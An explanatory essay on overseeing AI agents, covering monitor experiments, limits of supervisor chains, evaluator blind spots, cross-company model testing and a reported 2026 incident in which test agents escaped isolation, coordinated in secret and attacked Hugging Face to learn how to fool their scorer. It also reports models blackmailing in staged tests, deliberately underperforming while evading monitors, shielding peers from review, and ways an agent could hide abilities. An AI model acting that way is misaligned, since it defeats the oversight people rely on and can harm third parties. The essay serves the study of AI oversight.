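Some experiments show clear benefits from monitoring, including one whose monitor isn't a language model. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) had two agents play a detective game. One agent knew only what the culprit looked like, the other knew only the suspects, and they had to exchange information until the first could name the right suspect. By "rogue" the researchers mean an agent whose confusion can ruin the whole task, rather than one that intends harm.

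Their monitor was a simple statistical program. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and these probabilities are more evenly spread when the model is uncertain. The monitor measured this spread wherever an agent mentioned a suspect. The researchers had trained it on 210 games with known outcomes to estimate the chance that the current game would succeed. If the estimate fell too low, the system restarted the game.

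For the language model Qwen-2.5-72B, the results were:

| Method | Games won |
|---|---|
| No monitoring | 59.8% |
| Best monitor, up to one restart per agent | 70.1% |
| Best monitor, up to two restarts per agent | 72.2% |
| Worst monitor | 62.0% |
| Resetting only the agent that triggered the alarm | 56.6% |
| Best comparison method | 62.5% |

Extra attempts probably explain only a small part of the gain. The best comparison method used slightly more turns than the monitor with one restart, but won far fewer games. The monitor's quality also mattered, since the worst monitor did no better than the comparison method. The largest gain in the detective games was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-70B with 14 suspects.

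Restarting the whole conversation worked better than resetting one agent. If an agent has shared a false statement, resetting that agent leaves the statement in the conversation, where the other agent can still rely on it. A full restart removes the statement without anyone needing to find the fault. Restarting is safe in a game, but it can't undo a payment or an email that an agent has already sent.

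Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms in games played by Llama-3.1-70B. In 48 percent, an agent had shared false information, and in another 28 percent, it had repeated questions, lost track of its role or forgotten something. They found no clear fault in the remaining 24 percent, which may have been false alarms. In this game, a false alarm usually only wasted some turns.

They also tested groups of agents that shared a fishery and had to avoid exhausting it. With monitoring, the share of Qwen-1.5-110B's games in which the fishery survived rose from 35 to 55 percent, but there were only 20 games, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o's groups always survived, and monitoring raised their efficiency from 69.1 to 76.0 percent.

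The monitor had an advantage over a reviewer that reads only the agents' messages, because it used probabilities that the messages did not include. But it would miss an agent that was confidently wrong, including one that repeated a mistake common to many models. It also needed training games with known outcomes, and comparable data is hard to collect for real work. The agents had to succeed in some of those games so that the monitor had successes to learn from.

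### Whether another developer's model is neutral

A reviewer model from another company seems a natural choice for a neutral third party, or at least a more independent partner. Using one removes some shared causes of failure, such as a flaw in one company's training method, and prevents a model from reviewing its own output.

Data from Kim and colleagues suggest that choosing models from different companies helps, but how much depends on the collection. On Helm, when two average models from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The rate was only 2.2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, so choosing another company would still leave it far above the chance level of 33 percent. The difference was larger on Hugging Face, where the rate was roughly 54 percent for models that shared a company and underlying architecture,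 compared with 40 percent for models that differed in both.

A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model, either. On Helm, one model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An owner who paired these two models would have gained almost nothing from the second on those questions.

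A stronger reviewer will usually miss fewer faults, but a larger share of those it misses may be ones the worker also missed. Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Both will miss the same fault 3.7 percent of the time. If two better models each miss only 5 percent, but with a correlation of 0.6, the joint miss rate is 3.1 percent. Halving each model's miss rate has reduced the joint rate by only about a sixth. The better pair is still preferable, but anyone judging by the models' individual scores would greatly overestimate the improvement.

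Using a reviewer from another developer does less to change how it responds to the consequences of its review. Peer-preservation appeared in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies, and critics shielded human employees about as much as they shielded other models. If reviewers are generally reluctant to harm whoever they review, a model from another company may be too. Hiding the consequences from the reviewer addresses this more directly, and the owner can do it with any model.

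Another developer's model is therefore best treated as a partly independent second opinion, and it is more useful if it can consult something outside both models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding (tying answers to outside sources) rather than from agreement. A reviewer that looks up the statute can catch an error that both models would have made from memory, and one that runs a program can detect that it fails. But an outside check won't catch a mistake it shares with the work. If the worker misreads 03/04 as 4 March when the customer means 3 April, and also writes the tests, the program will pass them all.

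## Adding supervisors above the pair

An owner who doubts both a worker and its reviewer can have a third AI check the reviewer, a fourth check the third, and so on. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) calls this a supervisory tower and argues that no finite tower can guarantee that the system at the bottom stays safe. The argument is about artificial general intelligence, which the paper treats as a system that can run any computation and rewrite itself without restriction.

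### The tower theorem

The theorem relies on three definitions:

- A safety property sorts programs into safe and unsafe according to the output they give for every possible input. At least one program must be safe, and a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe.
- Self-modification is a fixed procedure that turns each program into its next version. If two programs behave alike, their next versions must behave alike too.
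- The procedure is disruptive if it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and doesn't make the program without output safe.

According to the theorem, no finite tower of supervisors gives an algorithmic guarantee that the system at the bottom will stay safe if every supervisor in it can run any computation and modifies itself by a disruptive procedure.

The proof starts from a result that Henry Rice published in 1953. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it is safe. For any program Q, we could write a second program that runs Q and then behaves safely. This second program is safe if Q finishes, but unsafe if Q runs forever, because then it never gives output. The algorithm would therefore tell us whether Q finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

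Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to a different property, whether a program's next version will have the same safety status as the current one. No algorithm can decide this for every program either. The paper concludes that no algorithm can certify in advance that a self-modifying supervisor will keep supervising correctly. A second supervisor could watch the first, but it would need the same certificate, and however many supervisors are added, the one at the top has none.

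### Arbitrary programs and purpose-built ones

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, and many programs are easy to check. The proof of the tower theorem is invalid because it assumes that if no algorithm can decide whether any given supervisor is safe, then no algorithm can certify a particular one.

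In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its next version keeps the old answer to input 0 but answers nothing else. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe after one step. The paper claims that no algorithm can decide whether a program will stay safe, but an algorithm that always predicts it won't is right about every program that was safe before. The question is undecidable in this example only because the algorithm isn't told which programs were safe to begin with. Some other procedures for producing the next version do make the question undecidable even for safe programs, but a designer doesn't have to use one of them.

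An owner can also have the supervisor refuse any change it can't verify. In proof-carrying code, the AI must attach a proof that its next action is safe, and a simple program checks the proof. The checker can avoid ever approving an unsafe action because it is allowed to reject safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long, and that a self-modifying AI has to stop during each check. If a check takes an hour, the owner must either pause the AI for that hour or run an unchecked version. The method may be impractical for a language model, since nobody knows how to write a proof of safety for billions of learned numbers. But these problems show only that certification is difficult, and the theorem is supposed to show that it is impossible.

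Gumbau Mezquita concedes two exceptions to the theorem. First, an exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. A computer can check all of the roughly one billion states of a supervisor with 30 bits of memory, but a supervisor with one kilobyte has too many to check, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. Second, the theorem may not apply if the supervisor can choose only from a small set of permitted changes. It never applies to a supervisor that doesn't rewrite itself.

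To justify requiring such general supervisors, the paper argues that a weaker supervisor can examine only a limited set of inputs, so the AI could behave well on those and badly on the rest. For example, if the supervisor tests the inputs from 0 to 999, the AI can misbehave from 1,000 onwards. This defeats a supervisor that only observes outputs, but one that reads the code may find the line that makes the exception. A supervisor can also have help, like the weak referee whose two providers narrow their dispute to one addition.

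The part of the argument that survives is again the regress of monitors, which doesn't need computability theory. Adding another supervisor of the same kind only moves the problem up a level. The new supervisor may still be worth adding, depending on what it can notice that the levels below can't.

### What an evaluator can't rule out

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes what an agent notices as a partition of items into groups. Items the agent can't tell apart are in the same group, and it has to respond to them in the same way.

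Mahran's example uses 20 solutions to a problem, but four are enough. The final answer is either 3 or 8, and the reasoning is either valid or flawed. An evaluator that notices only the final answer sends an agent each of the four solutions. It accepts any reply it can't tell apart from the solution it sent.

| What the agent notices | Solutions it can't tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and reasoning | None | Can pass |
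| Answer only | The two 3s, and the two 8s | Can pass |
| Reasoning only | The two valid ones, and the two flawed ones | Fails |
| Neither | All four | Fails |

An agent that notices only the reasoning gives the same reply to the valid 3 and the valid 8. That reply can't match both answers, so the agent fails on one of them. An agent that notices both the reasoning and the answer can reply "valid 3" to both 3s and "valid 8" to both 8s. An agent that notices only the answer can do the same, so the evaluator can't distinguish these two agents. A pass therefore shows that an agent draws at least the evaluator's distinctions, but doesn't rule out that it notices more.

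This assumes that the agent always gives the same reply to the same item and remembers nothing between tests. An agent that can't tell two solutions apart could guess, but its chance of passing on both is at most 1 in 4. If the evaluator sends each solution five times, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. A pass doesn't show competence either, because an agent could pass by copying whatever it receives.

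If two agents give each other this test and both pass every item, each draws every distinction the other draws, so they draw the same ones. They also have the same blind spots, which neither can discover from the other. Even this result depends on honest grading, since an agent that wants to hide how much it notices can accept replies it knows are different.

A second monitor helps only if it can tell apart items that no existing monitor can. For example, adding one that notices the reasoning makes it possible to tell all four solutions apart. Adding one that notices only whether the answer is odd or even doesn't help, even if it seems like a different kind of monitor, because it sorts the four solutions into the same two groups as the first.

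Even together, the two useful monitors can't prove that an agent lacks an ability. An agent that notices both features and keeps replying "valid" now fails on the flawed solutions, but so does an agent that can't assess reasoning. An owner who took failure as a sign of concealment would therefore accuse both.

Perfect concealment is possible in theory but hard in practice. Mahran discusses 2025 experiments by Li, Phuong and Siegel in which language models deliberately did badly on tests. A monitor that read the models' reasoning and answers missed 2 to 6 percent of the successful attempts when the models had no information about it, and 16 to 36 percent when they did. An owner can also change the model, and the theory's limits on testing don't cover such changes. Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform, which significantly raised their scores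 in all 17 combinations of model and test.

A record that the agent can't alter helps too. If an agent writes its own report but not the system log, an owner who compares the two will catch any claim that the log contradicts. The agent can then lie undetected only about what the log doesn't record.

Mahran concludes that no evaluator in a chain of evaluators can be treated as the final authority. Every evaluator, human or machine, has blind spots, and finding them takes another evaluator with blind spots of its own. There may also be no clear way to rank evaluators. The agent that notices only answers can expose a gap in the one that notices only reasoning, and vice versa, so neither belongs above the other. An agent that notices both could check them, but it may miss a third feature, such as whether someone copied the solution.

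A particular task can still end the regress. If the owner cares only about the answer and the reasoning, a supervisor that can tell the four solutions apart is sufficient, even if it misses other things. Rahman answers the regress similarly, arguing that lapses don't need monitoring if they never change a monitor's reports. The regress remains a problem for anyone who wants to show that an agent has no hidden abilities at all.

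### Supervisors simple enough to inspect

An owner can choose a supervisor that is simple enough to check directly instead of a more capable one. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that a monitor that works by reasoning relies on the same capacity it is supposed to check, and so needs a monitor itself. On this view, only a direct interrupt can stop the regress. It halts the process when it detects a threat to a boundary, without weighing the benefits of continuing.

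A simple interrupt avoids a regress of reasoning, but it can still break or respond to the wrong thing. Many computers contain one called a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the machine unless the software regularly sends it a signal. An engineer can test the timer by withholding the signal. The owner still has to trust that it works between tests, although a self-checking design, like that of some comparators, can reveal certain faults in normal use. The owner also has to trust the signal, but like a server's heartbeat, it may continue while the program gives wrong answers.

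A supervisor can also be a program that both agents inspect. In one informal proposal, two AIs, Peter and Paul, create a watchdog program to find out whether they can trust each other.

1. Both can read the watchdog's code, but not its working memory, apart from the part where it publishes its results.
2. Both give it continuous access to their own code and values.
3. The watchdog searches for forbidden patterns and reports whether each AI is currently obeying the law.
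4. If it doesn't have enough computing power to read all of Paul's code, it reports that instead. The two can then lend it more, Paul can stop padding his code with comments, or Peter can stop trusting Paul.

Because of the last rule, the watchdog doesn't have to reach a verdict on every program, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. Peter and Paul check the watchdog themselves, so the arrangement needs no further supervisor. But each has to trust that the watchdog they inspected is the one running, and that the other AI uses the code it reveals. Checksums could help with both, but only if Peter and Paul trust the machine that computes them. The list of forbidden patterns may also be incomplete, and if it is part of the watchdog's code, Paul can study it to find what it misses. If Peter and Paul are language models, their values depend on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably recognise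 a forbidden pattern in them.

### Proving cooperation from source code

Two programs that can read each other's code may not need a supervisor. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that play the game once after reading each other's code. As with the two nodes that could repair each other, each program does better by defecting (not cooperating), whatever the other does.

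Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A program that instead cooperated only with exact copies of itself would stop cooperating if one copy contained a stray comment. Another option is to run the opponent's code to see what it does, but the simulations would never end if the opponent did the same.

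Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this outcome wrong at first when asked. The cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here, S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

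1. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, so S would be true.
2. The formal system can prove step 1 from the programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates too.

The two programs don't have to be identical or use the same programming language. The original argument puts no limit on proof length, but Critch proved that programs with a limited search also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

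FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would do better by defecting. Another program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a third program, which always defects. Barasz and colleagues proved that programs of this general type need such a third program to cooperate with FairBot and still defect against unconditional cooperators. The third program never has to play, since PrudentBot only needs to know how its opponent would treat that program.

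FairBot is safe from exploitation only if the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states this assumption when it restates the proof. The programs can't remove the assumption by proving it. If the system could prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for every statement S, Löb's theorem would let it prove every statement, including false ones. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust ordinary arithmetic, so the greater practical risk is that a program displays one piece of code and runs another.

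The same method could verify monitoring. Suppose a monitor's code compares two numbers and raises an alarm if they differ. Its partner can prove from the code that the monitor will catch every mismatch, without waiting for a fault or planting one. This makes two simple programs that monitor each other another counterexample to the strong form of the claim. The weak form still holds, because the proof assumes that the code is genuine and the machine runs it correctly.

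### Making both agents responsible

An owner may instead arrange the work so that either agent can prevent harm, whatever the other does. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, the agent had a strategy that was certain to prevent it. An arrangement has two-oversight if at least two agents are responsible for each possible harm.

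The main example has six factories around three lakes. One after another, each factory dumps a load of pollutant into one of the two lakes it can reach. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four dump into it. An agent called Pink controls the first three factories, and another called Purple controls the last three. Each of Purple's factories can reach the same two lakes as one of Pink's.

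If Pink puts one load in each lake, the fish live, because Purple can add at most two to any lake, for a total of three. Purple can also protect the fish by putting one load in each lake, whatever Pink has done. So if fish die, either agent could have prevented it.

Other arrangements leave nobody responsible. Suppose there are only three factories, each with its own agent, and two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake. The first factory uses lake A and the second uses lake C. The third can reach only A and C, so fish will die in one of them. None of the three agents ever had a strategy certain to save all the fish. This smaller example cannot have two-oversight, however control is divided.

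Mohsen and Naumov proved that if two-oversight is possible with any number of agents, it is possible with two. They also found an efficient algorithm that either finds a division of the decisions that works or shows that none does. It counts how many avoidable mistakes separate each situation from harm. If the starting situation is at least two mistakes from harm, one agent makes the decisions in situations two mistakes away and the other makes those in situations one mistake away, so harm requires a mistake from each.

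For a pair, this means both agents are at fault after a disaster, because both failed to prevent it. It also protects against one rogue agent, as long as the other acts safely. But responsibility in this sense doesn't require either agent to check on the other. Pink and Purple can each keep the fish alive without looking at what the other does. If Purple always spreads its loads evenly, Pink can be careless for years, and an owner who sees only healthy fish won't know.

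The owner also has to trust the description of the choices and the harms. Suppose three loads are actually enough to kill the fish. Pink can no longer protect them alone, because Purple can add two loads to a lake that already has one. Purple can still protect them alone if each of its factories uses the lake that Pink's matching factory didn't, because every lake then gets two loads. The fish would depend on Purple, but the owner would believe that either agent could save them.

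## Two AI companies that tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public language models, and both published their results on 27 August. They were competitors, so each had a commercial interest in how the other's models looked.

### What each company tested

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's tests of two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the public developer interface, and each relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models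 rather than products such as ChatGPT, which add their own instructions and filters.

OpenAI could see more of Anthropic's models than Anthropic could see of OpenAI's. OpenAI read Claude's written reasoning and quoted from it, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

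Anthropic's main tool was an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual safety training. The agent invented situations based on 250 short instructions and played the user in long conversations with each model. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

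Anthropic found no model badly misaligned, but all of them did something worrying in some tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning attacks or making drugs, and asking directly was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 sometimes helped too, but it resisted more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise, and in the worst cases models came to encourage a user's apparent delusions. In separate staged scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent.

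OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

| Area | What the model had to do | Main result for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Keep to the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the others |
| Jailbreaks | Resist prompts written to get round its safeguards | Lower scores than o3 and o4-mini, partly because of grading errors |
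| Factual questions | Answer from memory or admit uncertainty | Few wrong answers, but refusals as high as 70% |
| Scheming | Complete 13 staged tasks without cheating or lying about it | Sonnet 4 was among the best models and Opus 4 among the worst |

The automated grader tended to wrongly mark down polite redirection. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. The grader failed Opus 4 for telling the landlord to apply lawful criteria equally to every applicant. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that most of Claude's apparent deficit on the test came from the grader.

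Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and the unfamiliar format probably caused most of the tool-use errors by OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors of this kind in about 6 percent of conversations. OpenAI had developed nearly all of its scheming tasks by looking for situations where its own smaller reasoning models failed, so it may have missed situations where Claude would fail. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

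### What the results reveal about each company's own testing

The exercise produced a lot of evidence about six models but very little about how thoroughly each company had already tested its own. When Anthropic finds a fault in GPT-4.1, OpenAI may have missed it, or may have known about it and released the model anyway. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had seen similar strengths in its reasoning models internally. But neither company published a list of the faults it had known about before the exercise.

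Such a list would give a rough measure of how well a company's testing finds faults. Suppose Anthropic finds 40 distinct faults in a model, and OpenAI had already recorded 30 of them. OpenAI's testing would have caught 75 percent of the faults Anthropic found. To prevent OpenAI from adding to the list afterwards, Anthropic could ask for its checksum before sharing any results. The measure would still leave out faults that both companies missed, and it would overstate how well OpenAI's testing worked if the two used similar tests. Each company could also plant a flaw in a model to see whether the other found it, but neither reported doing so.

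The exercise was also limited to models already on the market. Neither company examined how the other trained its models or monitored the ones it used internally. A company could do well in an exercise like this and still have poor control over its most capable systems.

### Whether a rival would be harsh or lenient

A company may win customers if its competitor's models look unsafe, and it can make them look that way without lying by choosing which measure to report. On one of OpenAI's factual tests, the Claude models and o3 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but o3 answered far more often. Suppose two models are right on half of the questions they answer, but one answers 30 out of 100 and the other answers 90. The first gives 15 right and 15 wrong answers, and the second gives 45 of each. A critic could fault the first for giving fewer correct answers or the second for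 making more errors. OpenAI described both sides of this trade-off.

Rivals also have reasons to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI were writing about each other at the same time, so a harsh report could provoke one in return, and both companies would suffer if the public came to distrust AI in general. They exchanged their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This helps correct mistakes, but it also gives each company a chance to ask for gentler wording.

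Some of the published findings went against the tester's own interest. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, and reported that Claude models were much more successful than OpenAI's at carrying out sabotage without a monitor noticing, although it attributed most of this gap to its test software. OpenAI ranked Claude first at handling conflicting instructions, and its corrections to the grading errors favoured Claude. These results make it unlikely that either company set out to damage the other, but they are as consistent with leniency as with fairness. An outsider would have to rerun the tests to tell which it was, and Anthropic was releasing some of its test materials to make that easier.

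Bowman and colleagues expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and testers often need experience with models they don't normally use. OpenAI thought that independent bodies, such as the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, could be especially useful in standardising the test software.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

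Both companies had begun to let outsiders examine their work more closely before the summer of 2026. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers and found it very low but not negligible. Anthropic published a review of that assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, which Anthropic hadn't been able to do when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025.

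A more difficult case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents. Some of the agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

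Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover, and these excluded a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the terms of its work, and it stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text noted a removal.

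An investigator who relies on a company for evidence needs a way to tell whether any is missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

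OpenAI would have had to remove both an agent's transcript and its messages to hide the agent from this check. The check is less useful against a company that controls both and is willing to alter them. The agents might also have altered the messages. According to OpenAI, they had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board by the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much but couldn't rule it out.

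There were also far too many transcripts for people to read. Even if they averaged only a million tokens (pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long), one person reading full time would need more than 30 years. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The copies made mistakes that METR took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they studied. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR saw no sign that the copies had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

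The investigators were outside OpenAI, but their main tool could fail for the same reasons as the agents they were investigating. Using another company's model would have reduced this problem but not eliminated it, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. METR also couldn't run experiments on the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident.

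METR disclosed that it needs good relations with AI companies and that it worried a damaging report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. These concerns affected how it drafted and redacted the report, although it stood by its conclusions. METR had a reason to be lenient because it could lose access, much as a rival might be lenient for fear of a harsh report in return.

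According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR has since called for independent investigations that also look for the root cause of an incident. Investigators would ask, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the company's planned fix would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. People in the industry call these evaluators "embedded evaluators."

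Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, a model in use inside the company may already have done harm. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which testing the model alone can't reveal. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

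On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Each company chose its own evaluators.

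| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Messages, transcripts and staff, for dates that OpenAI chose | Its findings, after OpenAI removed non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | About as much as an employee | The results of its risk assessments |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |

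Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. For example, METR can set its own priorities only within one large training run. METR can still look for faults that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Its findings would be direct evidence of how well OpenAI watches its own models, which the 2025 exercise couldn't provide.

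OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed on 29 September. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording does not specify who pays the evaluator, what it may see or whom it reports to. A company could meet the accord's terms with an evaluator that has much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

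Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires annual audits from 2028. A company can't back out of a legally required audit as it could a voluntary one. But the requirement doesn't by itself make the auditor independent if the company can still choose the auditor and decide which documents to hand over.

### Paying for an independent opinion

Anthropic's conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with the firm. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't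 have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Nonprofits with their own funding avoid this conflict, and Anthropic was discussing trial arrangements with some. But an evaluator that takes no payment may still depend on the company for access, as METR does, and a company that dislikes one evaluator's report can invite a different evaluator next time. The usual reply is that voluntary access is better than none, and that evaluators can protect themselves by publishing the terms they work under. METR (2026) did more when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, publishing its original review, an updated one, and an account of how they differed.

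### Secrets and the people who know them

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can examine the evidence in private and publish a conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, and a company could use confidentiality as an excuse to remove embarrassing findings.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI address part of this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, so readers would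 at least know information is missing.

This only works if employees are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this description. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who fears losing their job may tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator has no easy way to know what was left out.

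### Whether outsiders are up to the job

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security specialists. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would have to read as much as the employees do while also designing their own tests, so something would go unreviewed. He still preferred six evaluators to none and suggested Anthropic add more as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

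One answer to Krell is to give a small team a narrow task. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo have four months to assess four such claims, including that training didn't reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. This is much more manageable than auditing a whole company. But the evaluators don't check risks that the claims don't cover, and a favourable verdict can't rule out a fault that Apollo's tests can't reveal.

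In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI jointly designed the scheming tests that OpenAI ran on Claude. Apollo therefore knows this kind of test well, but if the designers overlooked a form of scheming then, Apollo and OpenAI may both overlook it again. Having several evaluators helps only if they use different methods. Goodfire, for instance, studies what happens inside a model instead of how it behaves. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

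Outside testers can also cause harm, because a test of hacking ability is dangerous if the model can get out of it. When a model reached another company's systems, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that tests Meta's models. Google also confirmed breaches during a test by Irregular. Meta had an interest in where the blame fell, so its statement alone doesn't establish who was at fault. AI companies have made similar mistakes on their own, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. After a breach, a company and its tester can each blame the other, and someone else may then have to examine the settings and logs of both.
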